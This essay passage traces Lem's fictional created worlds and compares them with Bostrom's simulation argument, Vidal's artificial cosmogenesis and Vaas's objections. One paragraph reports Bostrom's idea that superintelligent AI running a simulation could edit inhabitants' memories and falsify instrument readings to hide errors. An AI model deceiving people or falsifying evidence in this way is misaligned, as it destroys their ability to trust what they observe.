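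Lem expects a created world to depend on energy from outside, perhaps from a star cluster, but he treats this as a matter of physics and doesn't ask whether the builders would have a duty to maintain the supply once people lived there. Diverting the power to another use would kill everyone inside. Dobb at least recognises a duty to delay the end, though he doesn't say whether his superiors would be wrong to order it.

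## Did Lem anticipate the simulation argument and later ideas of universe-making?

In 1964 Lem had nearly all the premises of the simulation argument, but he did not combine them. His created worlds contain conscious people who cannot tell that anyone made them, and he never asked how sure we can be that we are not such people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked that question in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003).

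### The simulation argument

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate-independence, the view that a mind does not need living tissue. In his version, a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses. Anyone who thinks that consciousness needs living cells can reject the argument at this assumption, and will have to reject Lem's created worlds too.

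Bostrom then calculates how much computation it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humanity. He estimates that one brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, the total is between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 every second. A civilisation with such machines could therefore run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of its forebears detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom calls such a civilisation posthuman.

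He then works out what share of all people would be simulated:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and have the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that those interested civilisations run.

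The 1 stands for a civilisation's original, unsimulated history. The formula assumes that a simulated history has, on average, as many people as an original one, so population cancels out.

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those runs a million ancestor-simulations, then f_P f_I N_I is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the interested civilisations run only one simulation each, f_sim drops to about 0.0001.

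Bostrom thinks that N_I would be extremely large, in which case f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

Bostrom needs what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the third alternative to a belief about ourselves. If a fraction *x* of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence of which group we belong to, then we should believe with confidence *x* that we are simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If a fraction *x* of people carry it, then until you are tested, you should believe with confidence *x* that you carry it.

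None of this proves that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he assigns the third a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

### What Lem had, and what he left out

The inhabitants of Lem's worlds are patterns of impulses in a machine, so Lem, like Bostrom, assumes that minds can run on something other than brains. He also describes worlds nested inside worlds, as Bostrom does, and his inhabitants cannot detect their world's origin. Bostrom mentions that simulators could reward or punish people after death, much as Lem's Designers planned to.

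Lem also imagines a vast number of possible makers, but he uses the number only to argue that someone will probably try to build a world. He doesn't compare the number of people who would live in such worlds with the number who would live outside them. He writes bluntly that "we have not been created by anyone", or at least not by a personal being, but gives no argument for this. An empiricist in a created world could write the same sentence on the same evidence and be wrong. Lem describes such empiricists on the same page but doesn't apply the point to himself.

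Counting civilisations might not have changed Lem's mind. Suppose that one civilisation in a million starts a series of nested worlds, with one civilisation in each. Lem's time limit leaves room for about 4,000 worlds in a series, so there would be 4,000 created civilisations for every million uncreated ones, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Even a full series of 100,000 would make the share only 9 per cent. But if that one civilisation made a billion worlds, 99.9 per cent of civilisations would be created. The share depends mostly on how many worlds each maker produces, and Lem's makers produce very few.

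Lem's builder could run more than one world, even though his machine is only as big as ten Moons and Bostrom's computer would have the mass of a large planet. At room temperature, Lem's machine could shed the heat from erasing about 3 × 10^37 bits a second. If each operation erases one bit, this is far below Bostrom's 10^42 operations a second, but the machine could still simulate a million complete human histories in about ten hours. Lem's builder runs a single world for billions of years because he wants the seas, the weather and the whole of evolution as well as the minds.

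Bostrom's simulators leave most of that out. They can omit the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. Bostrom therefore says that Vazza's enormous energy estimates "miss the point", because they are for a complete simulation. If someone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. They can also falsify the readings of scientific instruments. He imagines superintelligent AI doing this work.

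These savings leave the inhabitants worse off. A physicist in one of Lem's worlds studies the laws that govern it, while a physicist in one of Bostrom's may be studying results that somebody made up a moment earlier. Virtual realism's defence, that simulated people's ordinary beliefs are true, is therefore weaker for her than for people in Lem's worlds.

The physics also differs, because Lem's Cosmogonist chooses new laws, while an ancestor-simulation copies its makers' world, at least as far as its inhabitants can see. Bostrom explains in the FAQ that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. It is not clear that we should be indifferent between being ourselves and being some very different kind of observer. We know that we aren't personoids in Dobb's eight-dimensional world, so however many worlds of that kind exist, they give us no reason to think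 that we were made. Only created worlds that look like ours from inside could give us such a reason, and Lem was more interested in worlds that don't.

### Professor Corcoran's boxes

Lem had come closer to Bostrom's question in a 1961 short story, three years before the *Summa*. The space traveller Ijon Tichy visits Professor Corcoran, whose electronic brains sit in a row of iron boxes, each wired to a large drum of recorded sights, sounds, smells and touches. The brains believe they are people with bodies and ordinary lives. One of them has begun to suspect the truth, and Corcoran calls him the madman of that world.

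Corcoran's boxes fall between phantomatics and cosmogonic engineering, because he has made the minds but feeds them recordings and has not built a world for them to live in.

At the end Corcoran suspects that he is himself a box in somebody else's laboratory, and that this other inventor may be in the same position. The *Summa* includes the nested worlds but not this suspicion. Bostrom makes a similar point about whole civilisations. He argues that if we ever run ancestor-simulations, we will have strong evidence against his first two alternatives and will have to conclude that we are probably simulated.

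Corcoran, though, only suspects that he is in a box. He has built a few boxes, so he knows that they are possible and that he might be in one himself. To conclude that he probably is, he would need to know how many people are in boxes and how many are not.

### Did Bostrom get the idea from Lem?

There is no evidence that Bostrom took the simulation argument from Lem. His 2003 paper opens with a remark that many works of science fiction predict enormous computing power, but it names none of them, and Lem does not appear in the text, the notes or the acknowledgements. In the FAQ, Bostrom recalls combining two subjects he had worked on separately, the theory of how to reason about one's own place among observers and the study of future technology. He tried out a rough version on colleagues at conferences for a couple of years, and the rigorous form came to him one evening when he was a lecturer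 at Yale. He may have forgotten an earlier source, but the counting and the indifference principle, which Lem lacks, came from his work on reasoning about observers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose books Bostrom cites for other purposes, is a closer forerunner. In a 1992 essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec argued that powerful future minds would replay human history so many times that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays. This is Bostrom's third alternative, and Moravec had already based it on the number of replays.

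Bostrom could have read some Lem in English. The translation of "Non Serviam" came out in 1978 and reached many philosophers through *The Mind's I* in 1981, and the Corcoran story followed in 1982. Only the *Summa* was not yet available in English. But other writers had used the same idea. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1954), advertisers test their campaigns on an artificial town whose inhabitants don't know what they are. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3*, published in the same year as the *Summa*, has a computer-simulated city of conscious people, built for market research. Someone who got the idea of simulated people from fiction could therefore have got it from a writer other than Lem.

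Some authors credit Lem, but not with this. The Polish philosopher Leszek Koczanowicz, in *Life As Simulacrum* (2001), wrote that Lem had a theory of simulation earlier than most Western scientists, but he does not say that anybody borrowed from Lem. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) discusses the *Summa* at some length, but for its chapter on phantomatics and what Lem says there about individuality. Majewski finds significant similarities between Lem and the American posthumanists of the 1980s, who hoped to overcome human biology with technology, but calls the similarities "accidental". No use of the term "cosmogonic engineering" has come to light in writing on the risks of AI, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

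### Artificial cosmogenesis

The later proposal most like Lem's comes from Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Free University of Brussels. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal 2008) names Isaac Asimov and Greg Egan as novelists who imagined simulating a universe, but does not cite Lem. Vidal starts from the heat death, the state of maximum disorder in which no life could continue. He suggests that a distant civilisation might escape it by producing a new universe.

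Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, calls the project artificial cosmogenesis, by analogy with artificial life, whose researchers simulate life as it could be and sometimes try to build it. Soft artificial cosmogenesis simulates possible universes on a computer, while hard artificial cosmogenesis would make a real one. The simulations come first because they would show the makers which laws and constants produce anything interesting.

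The soft part is now useful for studying fine-tuning. Many physicists think that the constants of nature are fine-tuned, meaning that small changes to them would rule out life. Vidal (2012), in *Artificial Cosmogenesis*, objects that most arguments for fine-tuning change one constant at a time. If each of two constants can be raised, lowered or left alone, there are nine combinations, and changing one at a time covers only five. With 31 constants, Vidal calculates, this method covers at most 5 parts in 10^15 of the possibilities.

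Physicists who change several features of a universe at once have found more workable combinations. Victor Stenger varied four constants at random, over ten orders of magnitude, to generate 100 imaginary universes. In most of them, stars lasted long enough to make heavy elements. Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez designed a universe without the weak nuclear force, one of our universe's four fundamental forces. After they adjusted other constants to compensate, it still had galaxies, long-lived stars and most of the elements up to iron. Lem's Cosmogonist would have to do this kind of design work, and these results suggest that he would have a real choice of laws. Nobody has shown that such a universe would produce life.

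Lem's created world would count as soft, since it runs inside a machine. Vidal holds that a simulated universe remains a simulation, however realistic it is, whereas Lem says the inhabitants of his world are right to think it real. Vidal also dismisses the idea that we are simulated. He appeals to Leibniz's principle that two things with all the same properties are one thing, and argues that if we cannot tell a simulated universe from a real one, they are identical. But the principle covers all properties, including those we cannot detect. A universe that would vanish if somebody cut the power differs from one that would not, even if nobody inside can tell.

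Hard artificial cosmogenesis is further from Lem's idea. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (Vaas, 2009) reviews several physicists' ideas about it. In one, engineers squeeze about ten kilograms of matter into a tiny bubble at enormous energy. The bubble grows into a universe, but it creates its own space as it expands and so doesn't displace anything in ours. It looks like a microscopic black hole that soon evaporates from outside, and like a big bang from inside. Nobody knows how to concentrate that much energy, and some versions need negative energy in amounts that quantum theory may forbid.

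A universe made this way would solve two of the Cosmogonist's problems. Its connection to the host world closes by itself, so he has no exit to hide, and it needs no power from him afterwards. But he might never be able to look inside it, and he might not be able to choose its laws, which for Lem was the point of making one. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) points out that a programmer can ignore the laws of physics, while it is unknown whether the maker of a physical universe could give it new ones.

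Bostrom has sketched a version of his simulation argument about making new universes, which he calls cosmoformation. In this version, either almost no civilisations become able to make universes, or almost none of the civilisations that are able to make them do so, or we almost certainly live in a universe that somebody made. He expects to learn less from this version than from the original, because it would not be very surprising if making universes turned out to be impossible.

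### Do cosmic engineers explain anything?

Vidal also considers whether our own universe might have begun this way. Under this hypothesis, called cosmological artificial selection, engineers in an earlier universe chose our universe's constants, which would explain why those constants suit life.

Rüdiger Vaas, a philosopher of science at the University of Giessen, objects that this explains something complex by something more complex. Good explanations usually start from something simpler, as when Darwin explained elaborate organisms by variation and selection. The engineers also need an origin. If they evolved, their home universe suited life without anyone having tuned it, and the original puzzle now applies to that universe. It could have been simpler than ours, but it had to be complex enough to produce engineers.

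Vaas does not consider this objection decisive, and he is right. A watchmaker explains a watch despite being more complicated than it. The objection shows that cosmic engineers could not be the ultimate explanation of why any universe suits life, but it leaves open whether engineers made ours. We know independently that watchmakers exist, though, and have no such evidence of cosmic engineers. Vaas grants that the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger if we learned to make universes ourselves.

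He has two further objections to the simulated version. The first is that a simulated river makes nothing wet, though a virtual realist would reply that it wets simulated things. The second, more serious objection is that a simulation stops when its hardware fails, so moving into one would not save anybody from the heat death of the host universe. Lem had accepted this limit for his own worlds when he wrote that pantocreatics cannot create eternity.

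The charge of explaining the complex by the more complex applies to something Lem wrote later, but not to the 1964 chapter, where he does not use engineers to explain our universe. It also does not apply to Bostrom, who argues from the number of simulated people rather than from any feature of the world that needs explaining.

### "The New Cosmogony"

The last piece in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), the collection that contains "Non Serviam", is a speech by an imaginary Nobel laureate, the physicist Alfred Testa. He explains the theory of a neglected philosopher, Aristides Acheropoulos, who wondered why so old a universe shows no sign of engineering by advanced civilisations. Acheropoulos's answer is that we see their engineering everywhere and call it the laws of nature. In his theory, the oldest civilisations long ago became able to alter physics. They behave like players in a game, each adjusting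 the laws in response to the others without exchanging messages. Their moves include limiting the speed of light and expanding the universe, to make it hard for younger civilisations to talk to one another and form alliances.

This is the bolder project of steering the whole universe, which Lem raised in 1964 but declined to discuss. It also qualifies his claim that nobody made us. Although the players did not make us, they set the laws under which we evolved.

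Vaas's objection also applies to Acheropoulos's theory, though the regress is shorter. Acheropoulos's engineers came from an earlier state of this universe, so they don't require an earlier universe, but they do require original laws that nobody had changed and that happened to allow life. The theory is also very hard to test, since its supporters could call any law that physicists discover another move in the game. Lem attributed the theory to a fictional philosopher in a fictional speech, and did not have to defend it.
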